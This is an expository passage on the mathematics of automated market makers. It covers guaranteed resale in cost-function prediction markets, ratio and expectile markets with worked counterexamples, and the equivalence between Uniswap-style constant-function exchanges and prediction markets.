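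For the converse, suppose that a market meets both conditions and a trader holds any risky collection of contracts. Because Q is a group, the shares add up to a single permitted bundle w, which the trader can sell by moving the market from q to q − w. Let x be a price vector at q − w. By convexity, the trader receives at least x·w, which by quasi-openness is more than the least that w can pay. Frongillo and Waggoner instead add up the prices along the straight line from q to q − w. That line can pass through states outside Q, where quasi-openness does not apply, so using the price at the end point is safer.

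### What such a market can predict

A trader with belief p expects to earn v(r)·E_p φ + g(r) from report r. The belief affects this amount only through E_p φ, the expected payoffs of the securities. Suppose a share pays the number rolled on a die. One trader assigns probability 1/2 each to 3 and 4, and another assigns probability 1/2 each to 1 and 6. Both expect a payoff of 3.5, so both have the same best report.

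Many forecasts still fit this description, including a full distribution over n outcomes. In that case, n − 1 yes/no shares are enough. The operator may also relabel the reports, for example by displaying odds instead of probabilities.

The forecast is coarser than an expected value if the same report is best for a range of expectations. This happens if C has a kink or Q has gaps.

### The LMSR with whole shares only

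Suppose an LMSR on a single event, with C(q) = log(1 + e^q), sells only whole shares. The integers form a group and the price of a share stays strictly between 0 and 1, so the market guarantees resale. A trader who buys a share for 0.620 at q = 0 can sell it for 0.922 if the market has risen to q = 3, for a sure profit of 0.302. If the market has fallen to q = −2, the trader can sell the share for 0.078, for a sure loss of 0.542.

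| Shares sold, q | Trader can sell one share for | Trader can buy one share for |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.078 | 0.186 |
| −1 | 0.186 | 0.380 |
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.970 |

A trader whose belief lies between the two prices in a row has no profitable trade at that state. For example, q = 0 is the best report for every belief from 0.380 to 0.620. Each state has such a range, and the market's state shows only which range contains the predicted probability. The ranges become narrower towards 0 and 1, and there are infinitely many of them, so Theorem 6, which rules out resale for statistics with finitely many values, does not apply.

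*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) uses the width of this range to measure the information a market loses by selling in whole units. The paper shows that an operator can narrow the range by making prices respond more slowly to trades, but only by accepting a larger worst-case loss. In the LMSR, raising b from 1 to 10 narrows the range at even odds to 0.488–0.512 but multiplies the maximum loss by ten. Selling tenths of a share at b = 1 gives the same range without raising the loss.

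Smaller shares also help people with little money, but they do not satisfy bounded trader budget, because any minimum unit the operator sets is too large for some budgets. At q = 0, buying or selling one whole share risks 0.620, so someone who believes the probability is 0.9 but can afford to lose only 0.50 cannot trade. With tenths of a share, the smallest trade at q = 0 risks 0.051.

### Why bounded scores fail

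Lemma 13 implies, though Frongillo and Waggoner do not state it, that a scoring rule with bounded scores cannot guarantee resale, even if it elicits an expected value. If a risky contract d is in D, then so are 2d, 3d and every larger multiple, and these eventually exceed any fixed bound.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, is an example. On a yes/no question, the number of shares for a report r is the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0). For the quadratic score, this is 2r − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The trader who moved the report from 0.2 to 0.8 in the earlier example therefore held 1.2 shares. When the report was at 0.3, the trader could sell only 0.6 of them before it reached 0.

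The table compares three rules that all elicit the probability of an event. The maximum losses are for a market that opens at 0.5.

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Shares at report r | Operator's maximum loss | Guaranteed resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log r | log(1 − r) | log(r/(1 − r)), any real number | 0.693 | Yes |
| Quadratic | −(1 − r)² | −r² | 2r − 1, between −1 and 1 | 0.25 | No |
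| Square-root | −½√((1 − r)/r) | −½√(r/(1 − r)) | (2r − 1)/(2√(r(1 − r))), any real number | 0.5 | Yes |

Like the logarithmic rule, the square-root rule allows resale. Its cost function is C(q) = ½(q + √(1 + q²)), and its prices also stay strictly between 0 and 1. A designer who has chosen a probability as the statistic still has to choose a rule that allows resale.

An operator can use unbounded scores and still have a bounded loss, because the loss depends only on how far a score can rise above the opening score. Scores must then be able to fall without limit, so there is no limit on how much a trader can lose in a market with both guaranteed resale and bounded loss. For example, a trader who buys 100 shares in the LMSR at q = 0 can lose 99.3.

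The quadratic market still fails the resale requirement when it is written in shares. Chen and Vaughan derived its cost function, under which the price for a single event rises linearly from 0 at q = −1 to 1 at q = 1 and is constant beyond those points. If people may trade any number of shares, the share space is a group, but the market is not quasi-open. Once the price is 0, a holder can sell a share only for its worst payoff.

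### How the result differs from earlier axioms

Convex cost functions had already come out of an axiomatic study by Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*. They start with a fixed list of securities with bounded payoffs, and traders may buy any real number of shares in each. Their first axiom is path independence, which by itself implies that a cost function exists. The other four are:

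- Existence of prices: C is differentiable everywhere.
- Information incorporation: buying a bundle never lowers its price.
- No arbitrage: no purchase makes a profit at every outcome.
- Expressiveness: traders can bring the prices as close as they like to the payoffs they expect.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that C must then be convex, and that the possible prices must include every expected payoff that a belief could give, except possibly those at the boundary. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) starts from the same axioms.

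In the 2013 study, shares are an assumption, and the expressiveness axiom already refers to expected payoffs. Frongillo and Waggoner start with any statistic that a scoring rule can elicit and derive both the shares and the expected values from guaranteed resale. They also need no separate axiom against arbitrage.

Neither set of axioms implies the other. The quadratic market in shares satisfies all five axioms from 2013, which allow prices to reach the boundary, but it does not guarantee resale. The whole-share LMSR guarantees resale, but it falls outside the 2013 framework because nobody can buy half a share. Frongillo and Waggoner write that earlier work had established trade neutralization for cost-function markets, but by their Theorem 22 this is true only of open cost-function markets.

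Convexity also comes from different assumptions in the two results. Cotton (2026) points out in *Non-Convex Market Makers* that convexity in the 2013 axioms comes from information incorporation, not from the absence of arbitrage. An operator can prevent arbitrage with a non-convex cost function, as long as the average price of every trade stays within the range of possible payoffs. In Theorem 16, convexity comes from incentive compatibility.

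Guaranteed resale alone does not ensure that a market can elicit beliefs. Suppose a share pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, and the market prices trades with the cost function C(q) = 0.5q + 0.4 sin q. This function is not convex, but the average price per share in any trade is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a holder can always sell for more than the worst payoff. However, if a trader believes the event has probability 0.6, their expected profit grows without bound as they buy more shares. They therefore have no best report, and the market cannot elicit their belief.

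### Which share spaces are possible

Frongillo and Waggoner would like to prove that every share space splits into directions in which traders can buy any real amount and directions with a smallest unit, but they leave this open. If this is true, bounded trader budget would rule out the directions with a smallest unit, so only ordinary cost-function markets would satisfy incentive compatibility, trade neutralization and bounded trader budget.

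A standard theorem gives this split for every closed group, meaning one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For example, a market might sell one security in any amount and another only in whole shares. The difficult cases are groups that are not closed, such as the rational numbers.

Suppose an LMSR sells any rational number of shares. The sum of two rational numbers is rational, and prices stay strictly between 0 and 1, so the market guarantees resale. The market has no smallest unit, but it does not sell every real amount. A trader who believes the event has probability 0.8 would like to buy log 4 = 1.38629… shares at q = 0, and log 4 is irrational. Buying 1.386 shares is better than buying 1.38, and 1.3863 is better still, but no permitted purchase is best.

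Whether this counts as a counterexample depends on which beliefs the market has to elicit. Frongillo and Waggoner let the designer choose the set of beliefs on which a statistic is defined. If that set contains only beliefs for which the best purchase is rational, this market meets every condition of Theorem 16 and its share space does not split.

Now suppose instead that every belief strictly between 0 and 1 must have a best report. For a yes/no question, the share space must then be either all the real numbers or the multiples of a smallest unit. Any other group of real numbers has members in every interval but leaves out some number s. C cannot be straight over any interval, because the reports inside it would be redundant, so s would be the only best state for a trader whose belief equals the price at s. Since s is not permitted, that trader has no best report. This argument does not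 carry over directly to several securities, because C can then be straight along a line that contains only one permitted bundle, and that bundle need not be redundant.

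## Markets with weaker resale or without cash

Theorem 16 limits guaranteed resale to markets for expected values or coarser versions of them. Weak neutralization requires only that a trader can always raise their worst payoff. Frongillo and Waggoner looked for other markets that meet this requirement, and proposed markets for ratios of expected values and for statistics called expectiles. Their proof for ratios has a gap, and some ratio markets violate the axiom. Others satisfy it, so weak neutralization allows more kinds of forecast than guaranteed resale does.

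### Paying for one security with another

Suppose a manufacturer wants to forecast how many products customers will return next year for every product sold, and considers two outcomes equally likely.

| | Weak sales | Strong sales | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 1,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Products returned | 100 | 180 | 140 |
| Returns − 0.020 × sales | +80 | 0 | +40 |
| Returns − 0.028 × sales | +72 | −72 | 0 |

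The ratio of the expected values is 140/5,000, or 2.8%. The average of the two return rates is 6%, but a manufacturer who set aside 6% of the price of each sale would expect to save enough for 300 refunds and pay only 140.

To predict the ratio, the operator sells a security φ that pays 1 for every product returned. Traders pay for it in units of another security, b, which pays 1 for every product sold. At a price of 0.020, a trader expects to gain 40 by buying one unit of φ, and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 0.028, where the expected gain is zero.

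A convex cost function C sets the price, as in an ordinary share market, but the cost is now in units of b. A trader who moves the number of units sold from q to q′ receives

(q′ − q)φ(y) − [C(q′) − C(q)]b(y).

The price therefore settles at E[φ]/E[b]. The same market has a scoring rule,

S(r, y) = b(y)G(r) + G′(r)(φ(y) − r·b(y)),

where G is strictly convex and b is positive at every outcome. If a forecaster believes the ratio is R, their expected score is E[b] times G(r) + G′(r)(R − r). The second factor is the height at R of the line that touches G at r. Since G is strictly convex, that height is greatest when r = R, so honest reporting is optimal. With the G of the logarithmic rule, the score becomes φ log r + (b − φ) log(1 − r). In the example, a forecaster earns log r for every product that customers return and log(1 − r) for every product they keep.

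Bets on A given B have almost the same form. Let b pay 1 if B happens and φ pay 1 if both A and B happen, so that the ratio is the probability of A given B. Frongillo and Waggoner's definition excludes this case because b pays nothing if B does not happen, but the case still shows how resale can be partial. A trader who buys φ for 0.6 units of b can lose 0.6. If they later sell it for 0.3 units of b, they lose 0.3 if B happens and nothing otherwise, so the sale halves their worst loss but their total still depends on B.

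### The gap in Theorem 17

Theorem 17 states that a ratio market satisfies weak neutralization if G is differentiable and its slope takes every real value (with several securities, its gradient must take every vector value). In the proof, a trader who once bought v units of φ sells them all when the market stands at q. The proof tries to show that this sale has a positive payoff at every outcome:

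[C(q) − C(q − v)]b(y) − vφ(y) > 0 for every y.

This cannot be right, because such a sale would guarantee a profit, which Proposition 5 rules out. Frongillo and Waggoner first show correctly that the cost of any trade, in units of b, is less than the largest ratio of its payoff to b(y) across outcomes y. They then treat the cost as less than this ratio at every outcome, but a cost below the largest ratio may exceed the ratio at other outcomes.

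The theorem itself fails in a market with three outcomes, where φ pays 0, 1.5 and 1 and b pays 1, 3 and 1. Let C(q) = log(1 + e^q), which meets the theorem's conditions. A trader buys one unit of φ for 0.75 units of b, which moves the price from 0.650 to 0.835. Other traders then sell φ until the price is 0.25.

| Trader's next step | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
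| No trade | −0.750 | −0.750 | +0.250 | −0.750 |
| Buy another unit for 0.357 of b | −1.107 | −0.322 | +0.893 | −1.107 |
| Sell the unit for 0.172 of b | −0.578 | −1.734 | −0.578 | −1.734 |

Trades of other sizes do not help either. Buying any amount loses money at outcome 1, where φ pays nothing. Selling any amount at a price below 0.5 loses money at outcome 2, where the seller owes 1.5 for each unit of φ and the b received in exchange pays less than that. The trader's lowest payoff already occurs at both outcomes 1 and 2, so every trade lowers it.

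The failure in this example depends on the tie. If the trader had paid 0.74 units of b, a further trade could raise the worst payoff, but only from −0.740 to about −0.735. Other failures need no tie. Suppose the trader had paid 0.80, leaving payoffs of −0.80, −0.90 and +0.20, and the market is now at 0.5. At outcome 2, φ pays half as much as b, so a report of 0.5 already has the highest possible score there. Any move away from 0.5 would therefore lower the worst payoff, −0.90.

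A small change to the securities restores weak neutralization. Now φ pays 0, 0.75 and 1 in the three outcomes, and b pays 1, 1.5 and 1. The ratios of φ to b are still 0, 0.5 and 1, but b pays less than before in the middle outcome. In the next table, the trader again buys at 0.75 and the price again falls to 0.25.

| Trader's next step | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
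| No trade | −0.750 | −0.375 | +0.250 | −0.750 |
| Sell half a unit | −0.646 | −0.595 | −0.146 | −0.646 |
| Sell the whole unit | −0.578 | −0.867 | −0.578 | −0.867 |

In this market, outcome 1 is the only worst outcome for every buyer, because the middle payoff, 0.75 − 1.5a, is higher than −a at any average price a below 1. A buyer can therefore raise the worst payoff by selling a small enough amount. For every seller, the only worst outcome is outcome 3, and a small purchase raises the payoff there. Selling the whole unit, as the proof of Theorem 17 prescribes, can still lower the worst payoff.

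Trade neutralization fails in the same market. Every position is a combination of φ and b, and no such combination pays the same nonzero amount at all three outcomes. So a trader can remove all risk only by ending with a payoff of zero at every outcome, which requires selling at the price they paid. The market satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one, so Frongillo and Waggoner's wider claim still holds.

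### Expectiles

Their other example is the expectile, which the economists Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. The τ-expectile of Y is the number x at which

τ·E[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − τ)·E[max(x − Y, 0)].

The τ-expectile of Y is the mean when τ = 1/2. When τ = 0.9, it is the value x for which the expected amount by which Y exceeds x is one ninth of the expected amount by which Y falls short of x. If Y is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the mean is 5 and the 0.9-expectile is 9. Unlike a quantile, an expectile depends on how far Y falls from it as well as how likely Y is to fall on each side.

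One suitable score is the negative squared error, multiplied by 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below the report and by τ if it is above. In a market with this rule, the payoff to a trader who raises the report strictly increases with the outcome. In a median market, by contrast, the payoff is flat at both ends, so a trader's worst outcomes can lie on both sides of the current report.

Suppose τ = 0.9, the outcome y can be any real number, and a trader moves the report from 0 to 2. For outcomes below 0, the trader's payoff is 0.4y − 0.4, so the possible loss is unlimited. If others then move the report to −3, the trader can limit the loss by moving it to −5. The slopes of the two trades' payoffs cancel for very low and very high outcomes, and the trader loses between 2 and 18 overall, whatever the outcome. If the report had instead risen to 5, the trader could have moved it to 3 and secured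 a profit of between 1.2 and 10.8. In both cases the trader's total payoff still depends on the outcome, so the market does not satisfy trade neutralization.

In the full version of their paper, Frongillo and Waggoner state that every expectile market with a differentiable g satisfies weak neutralization, where g is the convex function that replaces the square in the general scoring rule. To prove this, they find a step down that lowers the slope g′ by as much as the first trade raised it. On an unbounded range, such a step always exists only if g′ takes every real value. They don't state this condition in the theorem.

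The omission matters when outcomes are unbounded. Take g(r) = √(1 + r²), whose slope stays between −1 and 1. A trader who moves the report from −10 to 10 raises the slope by 1.990. If others return the report to −10, where the slope is −0.995, a further step down can lower the slope by no more than 0.005. The original trader's losses still grow without limit as the outcome falls, so weak neutralization fails. If the outcomes lie in a bounded range, the condition is unnecessary. The trader then does worst only at the lowest outcome, and a small enough step down improves the payoff there unless the report is already at the bottom.

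### Exchanges that have no cash

In the ratio market, b takes the place of cash. On some exchanges, traders swap assets directly, with no unit of cash. The best-known example is Uniswap, which trades crypto tokens. It holds reserves of two assets and, ignoring fees, accepts any trade that leaves the product of the two reserves unchanged. If it holds 100 units of each, a trader who hands over 25 units of the first asset receives 20 of the second, because 125 × 80 = 100 × 100. For the next 25 units, a trader receives only 13.3.

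An exchange of this type is a constant-function market maker. It has a potential function Φ of its reserves q and accepts exactly the trades that keep Φ(q) constant. For Uniswap, Φ(q) = √(q₁q₂). Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2024), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, derive this design from four axioms:

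- No dominated trades: the exchange never offers a trade that asks for more of some asset, and no less of any other, than another trade on offer.
- Path independence: if a trader can make two trades in a row, they can also make the combined trade at once.
- Liquidation: a trader can hand over any bundle of assets and receive some multiple of any other bundle they name.
- Demand responsiveness: a trader who repeats an exchange gets no better a rate than the first time.

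For fixed starting reserves, an exchange satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is a constant-function market maker with an increasing, concave Φ. Earlier axiom systems assumed that a potential or utility function exists. For example, Bichuch and Feinstein (2022), in *Axioms for Automated Market Makers*, impose their axioms on a utility function and use them to compare how far trades move prices on different exchanges. They also describe prediction markets as fundamentally different, because bets pay out at a set time.

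Frongillo and colleagues show that the two designs nevertheless offer the same trades. Consider a prediction market with one share for each of n outcomes. A complete set, meaning one share of each, always pays exactly 1, so traders can pay in complete sets instead of cash. Suppose a trader buys a bundle v at state q and pays c = C(q + v) − C(q) complete sets. The operator has now sold q + v − c·1 in total, where 1 is a complete set. A complete set always costs 1, so

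C(q + v − c·1) = C(q + v) − c = C(q).

Every trade therefore keeps C constant. The conversion is Φ(q) = −C(−q), with the signs reversed because Φ is a function of what an exchange holds and C of what a prediction market has sold.

For the reverse conversion, let C(q) be the smallest number c for which Φ(c·1 − q) is at least Φ at the starting reserves. This is the number of complete sets that an exchange would need in order to hand over q and be no worse off than at the start. For Uniswap with Φ = k at the start, c solves (c − q₁)(c − q₂) = k², which gives

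C(q) = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)).

Suppose such a market opens with 100 "yes" and 100 "no" shares, so that k = 100. A trader who pays 20 receives 36.67 "yes" shares, and the price of "yes" rises from 0.500 to 0.590. The operator can lose at most 100, the value of the complete sets in the opening reserves.

With k = ½ and only one of the two shares on sale, this is the cost function of the square-root rule, so that rule is Uniswap in another form. The fraction in the rule's score should be (1 − r)/r, but Frongillo and colleagues print it upside down, which would reward forecasters for giving a low probability to what happened. They note that Yiling Chen and David Pennock had published the cost function in 2007 and that Manifold had already used Uniswap's formula to trade shares in outcomes. But nobody, they add, seems to have connected the cost function with Uniswap's formula.

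### Running out of reserves

A prediction market can create unlimited shares, but an exchange has only the assets in its reserves. An LMSR with b = 1, converted to an exchange by the formula Φ(q) = −C(−q), can owe 0.193 units of one asset if it starts with 0.5 units of each of two assets. To avoid this, it needs at least log 2 (0.693) units of each, an amount equal to the LMSR's maximum loss.

Frongillo and colleagues solve this by setting the scale from the reserves. They define Φ(q) as the number α for which C(−q/α) = 0. For the LMSR, α solves Σ exp(−qᵢ/α) = 1. An exchange that starts with 100 units of each of two assets then behaves like an LMSR with b = 144.3, whose maximum loss is exactly 100. This construction produces every increasing, concave potential function that doubles when all reserves double, including Uniswap's.

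Schlegel, Kwaśnicki and Mamageishvili, in *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers*, trace the difference between Uniswap and the LMSR to a single axiom. Both designs satisfy independence, which means that the exchange rate between two assets depends only on the reserves of those two. Adding scale invariance, under which doubling all reserves leaves every rate unchanged, gives a general form of Uniswap's rule. Adding translation invariance instead, under which rates stay the same when the reserves grow by one unit of every asset, gives the LMSR. Translation invariance makes sense for shares in outcomes, because one share of each is equivalent to cash, but one each of two unrelated tokens has no special meaning.

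### Liquidation compared with resale

For shares in outcomes, liquidation and the absence of dominated trades together imply trade neutralization. A risky bundle whose worst payoff is m consists of m complete sets, or a debt of complete sets if m is negative, plus other shares that never pay less than 0. By liquidation, the holder can exchange those other shares for β complete sets, where β must be positive because giving shares away for nothing is dominated by not trading. The holder then has a sure payoff of m + β, which is more than m. The quadratic market is consistent with this result, because selling a share at a price of 0 is a dominated trade.

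For other assets, liquidation is much less informative about risk, because a complete set may itself be risky. Frongillo and colleagues point out that prices on an exchange such as Uniswap give only ratios of values. If Uniswap holds 100 units of one token and 200 of another, the first is worth twice as much as the second, but these holdings don't determine what either is worth in dollars. They identify these exchanges with the earlier ratio market, where b is now one unit of every asset. They do not mention a correction to Theorem 17.

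The counterexample to that theorem is also an exchange of this kind. One asset pays 0, 1.5 and 1 and another pays 1, 1.5 and 0, so a complete set pays 1, 3 and 1. A trader who owns 0.75 complete sets exchanges them for one unit of the first asset, which may turn out to be worth nothing. After the price falls, the trader can liquidate that unit for 0.172 complete sets, which raises the lowest possible value of the trader's holdings from 0 to 0.172. But the payoff used in weak neutralization also subtracts the 0.75 sets that the trader gave up, and the worst such payoff falls from −0.750 to −1.734.

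### Later work on fees, liquidity and profit

The equivalence has let researchers compare mechanisms they used to study separately. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) uses it to treat automated market makers and scoring rule markets as equivalent, then compares them with order books, where traders post offers to one another. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) covers securities that pay out on combinations of outcomes, in both prediction markets and blockchain exchanges.

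Frongillo and colleagues left open how an exchange should adapt its liquidity, meaning how much people can trade before the price moves. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* studies this question for prediction markets, using several cost functions that share the same outcomes. Fees can also change liquidity. Many exchanges add a fee from each trade to their reserves, so later trades move the price less. *Trade-Adaptive Aggregation of Probabilistic Financial Forecasts* (2026) builds on a prediction market by Nueve and Waggoner (2025) that charges a fee on top of the cost function's price.

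Fees make the forecast less precise. If two tokens trade one for one and the exchange keeps 1% of whatever a trader hands over, a trader who values the first token at between 0.99 and 1.01 units of the second has no reason to trade. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that a market facilitates trade well exactly when it reveals beliefs well, but they prove this only for exchanges without fees. *Optimal Automated Market Makers* (2024) finds that the best design for an operator who wants a profit often includes a range of beliefs at which nobody trades. A strictly proper scoring rule cannot have such a range, because traders with different beliefs must have different best reports.
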